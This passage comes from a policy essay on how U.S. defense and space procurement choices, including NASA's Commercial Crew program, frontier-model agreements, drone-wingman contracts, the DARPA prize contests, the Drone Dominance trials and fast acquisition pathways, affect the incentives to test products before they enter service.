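A buyer can still abandon a sole supplier's product if it accepts the loss. According to the same review, the Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates for more than $3.4 billion before the basic design was complete. In November 2025 the Navy announced it was ending work on four of them.

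### NASA's two crew capsules

In 2014, NASA chose two companies to supply spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its Commercial Crew program awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX for its Crew Dragon capsule. NASA's evaluators had rated Boeing's proposal more highly, so Boeing could well have won if there had been only one award.

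SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Starliner's first uncrewed test, in December 2019, failed to reach the station. Its second, in May 2022, succeeded, although some thrusters failed on the way. In June 2024 NASA sent two astronauts up in Starliner, and five thrusters failed as it approached the station. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked.

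NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in a capsule whose thruster problem its engineers did not fully understand. It sent Starliner back empty in September and brought the two astronauts home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. Having a second supplier protected safety here, because NASA could act on its doubts and accept a longer mission. Without SpaceX, NASA might have bought seats on Russia's Soyuz capsule, as it had for years, but it would have had to rely on another government at short notice.

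The wish for two suppliers had also made the Starliner flight riskier. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators criticised the hardware testing and how managers had handled earlier thruster failures. They also found that the goal of keeping two companies able to fly crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Officials who wanted a backup had a reason to see Starliner's problems as manageable.

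NASA needed Boeing as a backup but already had a working capsule in Crew Dragon, so it could have delayed the crewed flight without losing access to the space station. The pressure to fly therefore came from NASA's policy of having two suppliers rather than an immediate need for a second. A buyer could reduce that pressure by paying the second firm to continue development and letting people outside the program decide when its product is ready.

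### Frontier models and the Army's Palantir agreement

The Pentagon also started with several suppliers when it bought frontier models. In mid-2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office made an agreement with OpenAI and, a month later, three more with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the companies were to develop "agentic" uses of their models, in which the software carries out tasks as well as producing text. The office would spend the combined $800 million only if it exercised every option.

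These awards were small for the companies. OpenAI had recently reported annualized revenue of $10 billion, so the ceiling on its award equaled about a week of revenue. A company would have little reason to weaken its testing for the award alone. It might have more reason if good early results could bring much larger orders, or if military approval helped it sell to other governments.

The overlap problem is also smaller for software, because a vendor can correct a model once for every user, whereas Lockheed had to rework each aircraft. The main work is testing the new version and changing any procedures staff have built around the old one. That work grows with use, so a buyer that deploys a model widely before testing it can still find it hard to withdraw.

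A buyer with four suppliers of broadly similar products can more easily reject one that fails a test, or reject one for other reasons. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on military use, it had other companies to turn to. A vendor that insists on more testing than its customer wants could lose business in the same way.

The Army's arrangement with Palantir, a data analytics company, is closer to a single large award. In 2025 the Army announced that it planned to buy up to $10 billion of software from the company. The agreement can run for ten years and combines 75 earlier contracts. Like the frontier agreements, it caps spending without committing the Army to a set amount, so the Army can respond to poor test results by ordering less. But the longer Army staff keep their data in Palantir's products and build their work around them, the more it would cost to switch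 suppliers.

In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), Toh and Gledhill warn that the military is buying a growing amount of AI without competition. Their evidence is mainly about price. For example, officials have classed the Army's licences for Maven, Palantir's system for analysing satellite and drone data, as a commercial product, which exempts the company from certifying its costs. Toh and Gledhill also note that technology contractors often disclose little about how they train and refine their AI. A buyer with no alternative supplier would have trouble demanding more disclosure, but Toh and Gledhill do not show that Palantir's software has had less testing because of the Maven agreement.

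### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program uses two aircraft suppliers and starts production early. The Air Force wants semi-autonomous drones that can fly alongside crewed fighters, carry missiles and gather information. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics from five bidders to build and fly test aircraft. The three other firms could still compete for production contracts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*.

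General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. In February 2026, the Air Force said that Anduril's drone had begun flying with inert missiles and that General Atomics' was expected to do so soon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. Two other companies, RTX Collins and Shield AI, had also begun semi-autonomous flight tests of their software, according to the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

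On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed about six weeks later. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the official in charge, as saying that an exercise went ahead with Anduril's drone during the week of the pause. Having a second supplier therefore kept part of the testing going and gave the Air Force less reason to rush the YFQ-42A back into the air.

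Helfrich said the response showed the value of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Accepting test risk is reasonable when an uncrewed aircraft is flying over a desert, because a crash there costs money and can reveal a fault before anyone depends on the system. The risk to troops falls only if testers finish looking for such faults before the drones enter service.

On 17 June 2026, four months early, the Air Force awarded both firms production contracts for a combined total of at least 150 drones by the end of the decade. It described the aircraft as ready for full-scale manufacturing, but TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* described the program as "still deep in the developmental phase". Anduril's first production aircraft will undergo further testing before entering service. Helfrich said the April crash had not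 affected the decision to choose both firms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

Neither drone had fired a live missile when the Air Force ordered production. Anduril's fired its first in July, at a digital target rather than a real aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). General Atomics' drone has since fired a missile from its internal bay, also at a digital target, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that a human operator will always decide when to release a weapon.

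The drones' first large exercise with crewed aircraft also came after the production decision. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported plans for it in September. That month the Air Force also raised its planned fleet to at least 500 by 2032, as he described in *Fleet Of At least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The F-35 followed the same sequence on a larger scale. A software fault should be cheap to correct across the drone fleet, but a structural fault would require work on every aircraft already built.

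The Air Force will probably still choose a single winner for the software that flies the drones on their missions. It put six companies in a six-year pool and gave three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) production options for an initial six-month phase. It will then fund one or two of them for another six months and choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the service chose the three for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". A company that spends a month of a six-month phase looking for rare failures loses a sixth of the time it has to show progress.

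The Air Force has included some protections. It owns the technical standard that connects the software to the aircraft, so it should be able to replace one company's software with another's, and it can buy licences from any of the six. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets operators' needs. This condition gives companies a reason to make software that works in service, but operators may take years to encounter a rare fault. The option to switch is most useful if the unsuccessful companies keep their software up to date, which they may not do without orders.

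Splitting the aircraft work has moved the competition to later orders. The June contracts cover the first three batches, and Helfrich did not say how the Air Force would divide them. Companies outside the program are competing too. Northrop Grumman, which lost in 2024, has flown its own drone, hoping to win part of the future fleet, as Rogoway (2026) reported in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*.

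The effect on testing depends on how much work the firms are still competing for. In the two-firm example, suppose the firm with the better demonstration gets 70% of the order and the other gets 30%, and each firm's liability is proportional to its share. The liability needed to keep a firm testing falls from $2 million to $0.8 million. If the same demonstration also decides the split of later orders worth four times as much, the liability needed across all the orders rises to $4 million. The Air Force could avoid this by judging each new batch on fresh evidence, including faults that testers found in the last one. Helfrich has said that the number of drones the Air Force orders from each firm will depend partly on how well the firm delivers "capability at speed and scale".

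## Prize competitions and fly-offs

In a prize competition, the buyer announces in advance what it will measure, when, and what it will pay, and firms develop their entries largely at their own expense. A fly-off is a similar contest in which rival aircraft fly the same missions and the winner usually gets a production order instead of cash. In both, the buyer pays for performance it has seen rather than for a proposal, so an unknown firm with a good product can win. The weakness is that entrants have little reason to work on anything the score leaves out, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder.

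### What a score rewards

Suppose the Army offers a prize for the drone software that finds and strikes the most armoured vehicles on a desert course on a fixed day in October. With a month left, a team could teach its software to cope with fog and snow or collect video of that desert in October light, but only the video would raise its score. Keeping the course secret makes this kind of tuning harder, although teams can still guess that their software won't need to handle snow.

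The scoring rule also determines how cautious the software should be. Say a strike on the right vehicle earns 1 point and a strike on the wrong one, such as a civilian truck, loses *k* points. If the software puts the chance that it has the right vehicle at *q*, striking gains *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only when

*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If there is no deduction for striking a civilian truck, the best strategy is to strike everything. A deduction of 1 point makes striking worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a deduction of 9 points only above 90%, and a deduction of 99 points only above 99%. The organiser can therefore require as much caution as it likes by changing the deduction, but the deduction has no effect unless the course includes some civilian trucks.

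A scoring rule can also reward too much caution. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held a contest in which automated systems attacked one another's software and defended their own. Patching a program could interrupt it, and entries lost points for interruptions. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites one competitor's simulation in which an entry that did nothing would have come third.

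### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles qualified. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, getting stuck on an embankment after a little over seven miles, and DARPA did not award the prize.

DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles of desert near Primm, Nevada. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under six hours and 54 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. All but one vehicle went farther than the best had the year before.

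DARPA scored vehicles only on time, so it handled safety through the race rules. Vehicles first had to pass a qualifying event on a shorter obstacle course. During the race, a crewed vehicle with a remote emergency stop followed each entrant. DARPA closed the route to the public, set a speed limit for every stretch, and paused vehicles that got too close to each other. Paused time did not count, so officials could stop a vehicle without putting its team at a disadvantage.

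These rules protected people at the event, but they also removed much of what makes driving dangerous. No vehicle had to handle oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Teams received the route as a list of GPS points about two hours before the start, and Carnegie Mellon had people with maps and aerial images ready to refine it. The rules allowed this, but an ordinary car would have no such team. Stanford's engineers acknowledged afterwards that Stanley could not drive in traffic.

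Finishing the course once proved little about a vehicle's reliability, even in an empty desert. By the rule of three, 132 miles without a failure show only that failures happen less often than about once every 44 miles. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, and showing that a driverless car does better would take about 300 million miles without a death.

None of this reduced safety margins, because DARPA did not put Stanley into service. It ran a third contest in 2007 on mock city streets, where vehicles had to obey traffic law among other cars. Several of the engineers then joined Google's driverless car project, which began in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Engineers had taken two years to show in the prize contests that the idea could work, and it took another 15, mostly at private expense,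 to establish that it was safe enough for passengers.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA relied much more on the score in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch security flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest narrowed from 42 teams to seven finalists, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of its design. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that experts added artificial flaws to real programs, so many of the flaws were known in advance. The organisers also withheld the scored programs and made them different from the public examples. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated flaw-finding, notes that a system tuned to one program could not carry that advantage over to another.

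*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), which describes one finalist's system, gives the main values for the final. Each award's value fell steadily to half by the deadline.

| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 2 | 1 |
| A valid patch | 6 | 3 |
| A correct verdict on someone else's report of a flaw | 1 | 0.5 |

Teams could earn a bonus for correctly linking submissions about the same flaw. A patch was worth three times as much as a discovery, which makes sense because a flaw that someone has found but not fixed is still dangerous.

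The decay rewarded speed, but extra tests could still be worthwhile. Spending a fifth of the available time on them reduced the points by a tenth, so a system with an 80% chance of a correct patch did better to keep testing if that would raise the chance above about 89%.

Wrong submissions reduced everything a team had earned on the same challenge. If *r* is the share of its submissions that were right, the organisers multiplied its points by

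1 − (1 − *r*)^4.

The *SoK* review reports that a team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the winning system, says that false submissions significantly lowered the score and that teams also incurred penalties for submitting several patches for the same underlying flaw.

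For a team with only a few errors, though, the penalty was small. Suppose a system has made two correct submissions on a challenge, worth 8 points, and could submit a patch for another flaw. A correct patch would add 6 points. A wrong one would reduce the system's accuracy to two in three and lower its score by about 0.1 points. Ignoring the decay, submitting the patch raises the expected score if it has even a 2% chance of being correct. The designers wanted to leave room for experiment, which is reasonable in a research contest. But a volunteer who maintains the software would want far better odds before spending an afternoon reviewing a patch, and a patch that breaks the program could do more harm than the flaw it was meant to fix.

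The definition of a valid patch gave stronger protection. A patch had to stop the flaw and keep the program working, and after the contest the organisers checked by hand for patches that passed the automated tests but were incorrect. In the final they also ran each patch against the triggering inputs that every team had found, so the competitors in effect tested each other's work. A patch that blocked only the input its author knew about could fail on a rival's.

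Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. A user with only one of the systems should expect less. The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source. Each program's maintainers still decide whether to accept a patch, so a high score did not put any code into use.

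### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program orders drones that score well in trials. It began in December 2025 and has about $1 billion for small, cheap attack drones, most of which fly into their target and explode. West (2026), who now leads the unit in charge, gave the goal as more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. The plan has four phases, each built around a trial called a Gauntlet. The Department of War says the drones chosen after each Gauntlet are "fast-tracked for large-scale production".

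The first Gauntlet began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, with more than two dozen firms. Soldiers and other military operators flew the drones after two hours of training, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The ranking combined the drones' performance in long-distance and urban strikes, the operators' opinions, and each firm's ability to manufacture. Eleven firms won orders. The program's manager told senators on 5 March that the orders would go out "over the next few days" (DroneXL, 2026).

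DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes officials as calling the ranking "a snapshot" of how the invited vendors had performed on particular missions, not a statement about the best drones in the industry. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials later disclosed that only 24% of drones in that trial reached 10 km. The figure shows how immature the technology was when the orders went out, but it does not show that the Pentagon bought bad drones, because a drone with less range can still be useful to an infantry squad.

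Delivery took much longer than ordering. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered had been delivered by 25 August, and blamed a shortage of parts made outside China. The official tracker listed all the drones delivered by three of the firms, including the top scorer, as "pending inspection". Roblin thought this could reflect faulty components or just bureaucracy. Either way, the Pentagon was doing some checking between delivery and acceptance.

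#### What stood between the score and the order

The Pentagon added more checks for the second phase. The rules are in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), which the Navy's contracting arm for the program issued in April.

| Check | When | What a vendor had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | June qualifier | Show safe and stable flight |
| Mission | June qualifier | Fly 10 km, or enter a building through a window despite radio interference |
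| Production | Before Gauntlet 2 | Deliver 120 drones on time |
| Explosives | Before Gauntlet 2 | Get a joint safety board's approval of the payload, or a waiver |
| Parts | Every delivery | Meet limits on where components come from |

Drones from the production check's batch of 120 flew in the Gauntlet, so a firm could not win with a few hand-built prototypes and then ship different drones. Vendors also did not know all the scenarios in advance, which made it harder to tune a drone to the course.

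The explosives review was a safety check that munitions had to pass. The Drone Dominance Program ran a separate prize for munitions. The prize's minimum requirements included a visible sign of whether the payload is armed and a timer to keep it safe until the drone is clear of its operator. The safety board needed about 45 days to review each payload together with its drone. The government offered to pay for the winners' reviews, worth about $500,000 per firm, but did not promise they would pass. Paying for the review is a sensible use of public money, because a small firm that gets it free has less reason to want it waived.

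Gauntlet 2 took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Harper reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies, and that all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km. The Pentagon announced the results in mid-September and planned to buy about 60,000 drones. By 1 October it had ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026).

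Those numbers follow from the S2MARTS request, which projected orders for each place in two categories. First place would bring orders for 8,000 drones, second 7,000, and so on down to 4,000 for fifth and none for sixth. At the fixed price of $4,500 for a long-range drone, moving up one place within the top five was worth $4.5 million in sales, while moving from sixth to fifth was worth $18 million. Firms near the cut-off therefore had the strongest incentive to improve their score at the expense of everything else. Fixed prices kept firms from underbidding each other, but also let them keep whatever they saved on qualities the trial did not score.

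The Pentagon did not publish its scoring formula. It said it would heavily weight qualities such as speed of deployment, pace of attacks and strike accuracy. It also expected drones with advanced features, such as automatic target recognition and the ability to continue a mission after losing contact with the operator, to do better than manually flown ones. Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. These features help against jamming, but they also allow a software error to send a live warhead to the wrong place with nobody able to intervene. It is not public whether drones lost points for striking the wrong target, or how many.

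The trial was also limited by its number of flights, which averaged about 81 sorties per model. Even if every sortie had succeeded, the results would show only that the failure rate was below about 3.6%, which allows for up to about 290 failures in an order of 8,000. The request does not set a reliability figure for vendors to meet after the ranking. It requires them to update their training materials if they change the design, so the drones that troops receive may differ from the ones that were scored.

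Jamming is another gap, because limits on radio emissions at American test ranges make it hard to arrange realistically. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, the program's contact for testing, took questions about these limits in an industry session covered in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. He also said the program had been happy to get "the 60 percent solution" first and work out the rest later. His best argument was that the Pentagon will hold a new competition every six months instead of committing to one supplier for a decade. A firm whose drones perform badly for soldiers can lose the next round if field reports count towards the score.

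The latest round, Gauntlet 2.5, took place on 13 November at Camp Grayling, Michigan, and tested reusable drones that drop bombs. Eight suppliers competed, six of them Ukrainian. One of the others, Swarm Defense, built its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. A team working at that pace has almost no time to look for rare faults, which matter more in a reusable drone than in a single-use one. The third phase may have stricter software requirements. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* lists documents accompanying the request for that phase, including one on a software safety program for armed drones and a guide to the data vendors must supply for safety approval.

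### Ukraine's points for strikes

Ukraine lets the people who use the drones decide what to buy. Units upload video of their strikes and, once analysts confirm a hit, receive points that they can spend on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points. The government changes the values as its priorities change. It doubled the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12, and gave far more for capturing one alive, because Ukraine exchanges prisoners.

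This system rewards reliability without anyone having to score it directly. A drone that loses its signal or misses its target earns nothing and uses up a crew's time, so units have good reason to choose models that work. Units also judge each model over more flights than a two-week trial with newly trained pilots can provide, and against real Russian jamming, which American ranges struggle to reproduce.

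But the points record only successes, and nobody uploads videos of failed flights. A ministry that looked only at the strike videos could not tell a drone that hits nine times in ten from one that hits three times in ten and flies three times as often. Points also do not measure harm to civilians or friendly troops, which commanders have to prevent by other means. Some soldiers have complained that units strike already disabled vehicles to collect points.

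The scheme also depends on soldiers discovering faults in combat. That is defensible for a country under invasion, where a unit without a new drone may have nothing else to use, but the United States can usually test new equipment before fielding it.

### When a high score is enough

A prize erodes the safety margin when the buyer treats the winning score as proof that the product is ready. Even if the score covers everything that matters, it probably overstates the winner's performance. If 20 firms enter drones that all hit the target 80% of the time, and each firm gets 50 attempts, the best firm will typically hit about 90% through luck alone. A buyer who needs 85% would order from that firm and receive drones that hit only 80% of the time, even if the trial was fair and no firm tuned its drones to the course. The error grows as more firms take part.

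The remedy is a separate acceptance test after the ranking, with new trials, conditions the contest left out and a pass mark fixed beforehand. The buyer also has to be willing to reject the winner, which is easier when the runners-up are still in business. The prize can then be as narrow as the organiser likes, because it only has to identify promising candidates. The desert races worked this way in practice, since years of further testing came between the winning vehicle and the first passengers. Drone Dominance has something close to a separate test for explosives, which another body reviews, but not for the reliability of the drone or its targeting software.

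Cost is a weak objection to testing products this cheap. If every trial destroyed a $4,500 drone, the 299 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 would cost about $1.35 million in drones, or less than 4% of the price of an order for 8,000. Range time, crews and payloads would add to that, and a drone that failed would need more trials after each correction. Delay is the larger drawback, but the program's schedule already has room for some of it. Vendors have two and a half months to deliver the first half of an order, and testers could test the earliest drones while the factory builds the rest.

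## Fast acquisition pathways

Contracting and internal review can take months before any trial starts, and Congress has given the Pentagon several ways to shorten both. An other transaction agreement changes the legal form of the deal, while the middle tier, software and urgent pathways change which reviews a program must pass. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that the choice of agreement is separate from the choice of pathway, so a program on any of these pathways can use either an other transaction agreement or an ordinary contract.

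| Route | What it removes | What it delays | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | Standard contract terms, and often competition for the production order | Nothing by itself | Whatever tests the program's pathway requires |
| Middle tier | Most milestone reviews, and the Title 10 bar on full production before operational testing | Full operational testing, often until the program changes pathway | A demonstration in an operational environment |
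| Software pathway | Most milestone reviews, and usually the Title 10 bar | Some testing, until after the first release | Automated tests, user feedback and security authorization |
| Urgent fielding | Most reviews, and some legal duties if the Secretary waives them | Full testing, until after deployment | A short operational assessment and a list of known faults |

### Other transaction agreements

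Ordinary federal contracts come with standard clauses on inspection, cost records and rights to data. In an "other transaction agreement", officials instead negotiate from scratch the terms they think the government needs. Congress allowed DARPA to use these agreements for research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production across the Pentagon. Commercial firms often prefer them because they don't require building a special accounting system for one customer.

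The agreement affects testing through what officials remember to ask for, although it does not cancel any tests. For example, no standard clause gives officials access to an AI developer's training data, so they get it only if someone negotiates for it.

Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, adjusted for inflation. Most of the growth had happened by 2021, when spending included $3.4 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine. Spending fell to about $12 billion in 2022 before recovering. About 90% of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to prototypes. The Congressional Research Service report *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* put prototype agreements at less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending in fiscal 2017 and noted analysts' warnings that wider use could weaken oversight.

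The Pentagon does not know how many of these prototypes led to production. It reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of them, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts. Without this information, nobody can compare the later performance of products bought this way with that of products bought the ordinary way.

A firm that wins a competitive prototype agreement and completes the work successfully can receive the production order without another competition. A Department of Defense rule (2023) allows this even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. A competition for a small prototype can therefore decide who receives a very large order. Pentagon guidance also gives officials some freedom over what counts as success. A prototype can qualify by meeting its technical goals, meeting the measures in the agreement,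 or producing an unexpectedly good result that justifies production.

GAO examined 18 weapon programs with prototype agreements, and only two planned to go directly to production without a new competition. Ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for more development and testing before production. Two satellite programs planned to stay on prototype agreements indefinitely, replacing each batch after about five years, although they expected to field more than 100 satellites by 2026. The other four had not decided. GAO did not choose the 18 to represent all programs, but they show that officials who can skip a stage often choose not to.

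### The middle tier of acquisition

The middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2016, has two versions. Rapid prototyping gives a program five years to demonstrate a capability in an operational environment, and the armed services can give the resulting prototype to troops as an interim solution. Rapid fielding, for more mature products, requires production to begin within six months and fielding to finish within five years.

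The main loss for testing is that the bar on full production in the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* does not apply to middle-tier programs, because Congress excludes them from its definition of a major program regardless of cost. DOT&E can still put a middle-tier program on its oversight list and require an approved test plan, but it now oversees fewer programs than before.

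Two Army programs in GAO's review show how differently fast pathways can turn out. In one, the Army tried to extend the range of its self-propelled howitzer with a new turret and gun tube. The prototypes could not withstand repeated firing, and the Army cancelled the program in 2023. Engineers were still able to find the fault under the fast pathway, and officials acted on it before the Army had bought a fleet.

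The Army is adding a new missile to a mobile air-defense system. It intends to equip two platoons with 48 interceptors each by March 2028. It expects to move the program to the ordinary pathway for major weapons in fiscal 2028, when low-rate production would begin. The first soldiers may therefore receive the missile before it has completed the operational testing that the ordinary pathway requires. The commitment is small, and the platoons' experience could improve later versions, but these soldiers will depend on the missile in the meantime.

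Under the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a program no longer needs a new start to keep developing a product it fielded through the middle tier, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*. This saves paperwork when a program is improving something that works. It could also postpone the move to a pathway with stricter testing, since the program can keep issuing new versions through the middle tier.

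### The software pathway

A production decision means little for software, so programs on the software pathway are instead expected to show something useful within a year of first spending money and to deliver updates at least annually. Users try each release and report problems, and automated tests check that updates have not broken existing functions. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transaction agreements the default way to buy software on this pathway.

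An automated test for the Army's drone software might run each new version on 10,000 stored images overnight. That would catch an update that made the software worse at finding vehicles in sunlight, but it would not reveal a weakness in snow if none of the images showed snow. Because such tests are built up from past problems, they are much better at preventing those problems from recurring than at finding new ones.

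The pathway suits software whose mistakes users can see and undo. It is riskier for AI that selects targets, because a soldier who receives no alert about a hidden vehicle does not know that the system missed it and so cannot report the error. The Pentagon's 30-day goal for new models would make such misses even harder to notice, since users would have little time to learn about any one version.

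### Urgent fielding

The urgent pathway is for threats that troops already face, and its goal is delivery within two years. Congress wrote the basic rules in 2002. They required an operational assessment under procedures set by DOT&E, and testers had to report any faults to the officials deciding on deployment. But a fault could not automatically determine the decision. If the equipment was deployed before testing was complete, DOT&E was entitled to records from the field so it could finish the evaluation.

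When an equipment shortage was causing casualties, the Secretary could also waive laws and regulations on research, testing and the choice of suppliers. The safety margin under these rules can be negative, and everyone involved may know it. The rules do preserve the commander's knowledge of this shortfall, which is very useful if the testers had enough time to discover it.

Even urgent programs can be slow. GAO describes an Army air-defense vehicle program that began on this pathway in 2018 and used three prototype agreements to speed up the work. The first vehicles reached soldiers in 2021, and a full battalion had them in fiscal 2024. The Army then bought the remaining vehicles under an ordinary contract.

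### The Army's IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted from a commercial product to show soldiers maps, night vision and aiming information. The program used both an other transaction agreement and the middle tier pathway.

In November 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft about $480 million to develop prototypes, and in March 2021 it awarded the company a production agreement that could run for ten years and reach $21.9 billion. Soldiers had tried several versions over more than two years by then, but the sequence was still risky because the production agreement came more than a year before the operational test. Toh and Gledhill date the larger sum to 2018, which wrongly suggests that the Army committed to production before it had a prototype.

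The production ceiling was about 46 times the value of the prototype agreement. If Microsoft expected a similar profit rate on both, the liability formula for the two-firm contest implies that the production order raised the cost of failure needed to keep a bidder testing by roughly the same factor. That increase is a reason to set a demanding standard for leaving the prototype stage, but the Army had not set one for the most basic question, whether soldiers would accept the headset. In April 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that program officials had not defined "minimum user acceptance levels", and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

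Soldiers had given the program plenty of feedback, but without a minimum acceptable level of approval, officials could not judge whether the feedback was favorable enough and had no baseline for measuring the safety margin. An agreement with negotiable terms makes it easier to leave out such a minimum, but an ordinary contract would not have prevented the omission, because someone still has to choose the number.

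In the operational test in May and June 2022, most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. In one live-fire exercise, they hit fewer targets and took longer with the headset than with their existing equipment. Congress then refused most of the $400 million the Army wanted for another 6,900 headsets and gave the Army $40 million to work on a better version.

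By April 2025 the Army had spent or committed about $1.4 billion, roughly 6% of the ceiling. Anduril took over the program from Microsoft that year. In September the Army awarded new prototype agreements to Anduril and to Rivet, a smaller company. So the inspector general's worst case did not happen. The fast process weakened the standard and led to an earlier production agreement, but it kept the operational test, which gave Congress a reason to stop the purchase. The Army lost several years and a large sum, but it did not send a whole infantry force into combat wearing the headset.

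### Drone boats and Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years. According to press accounts, it had delivered hundreds by the deadline, and some of the products were unreliable or slow to manufacture. A special operations group took over the work.

Some of the most serious reported failures involved uncrewed boats off California in 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected commands and stopped in the water during a Navy exercise. Sailors later warned that lives would be at risk if the company did not fix the problems. Reuters reported two further accidents. In one, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the sea. In the other, in July, a boat stalled, and another hit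 it and rode over its deck.

Anduril defended its failures as a normal part of developing a product quickly. That defence is reasonable for the May exercise. The boats stopped because their software was designed to idle when something went wrong, and the Navy learned about the problem in an exercise rather than a war. Counting the stopped boats also overstates the number of separate faults. If a dozen boats run the same software and reject the same command, testers have found only one fault.

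This defence is weaker for the capsizing. A test is supposed to put equipment at risk, but its planners should be able to keep people out of the way. A boat that can accelerate under tow needs a reliable way to cut its engine before anyone attaches a line to it. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and other companies' software. Engineers can find many such faults while the boat is tied to a dock.

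After the failures, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. That is evidence that the testing worked. But the Navy was already buying boats in quantity from BlackSea, whose vessels were involved in both accidents Reuters described. An order already under way gives officials a reason to call a fault minor, as the F-35 program did on a much larger scale.

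The reports do not give the number of successful runs, so they cannot establish a failure rate. They also overrepresent dramatic accidents, because a boat that merely misses a target is unlikely to make the news. Better evidence of weak safety would be a fault that recurred after it was supposedly fixed, or an order that went ahead while testers were still asking for a fix.

### The alternative test and evaluation pathway

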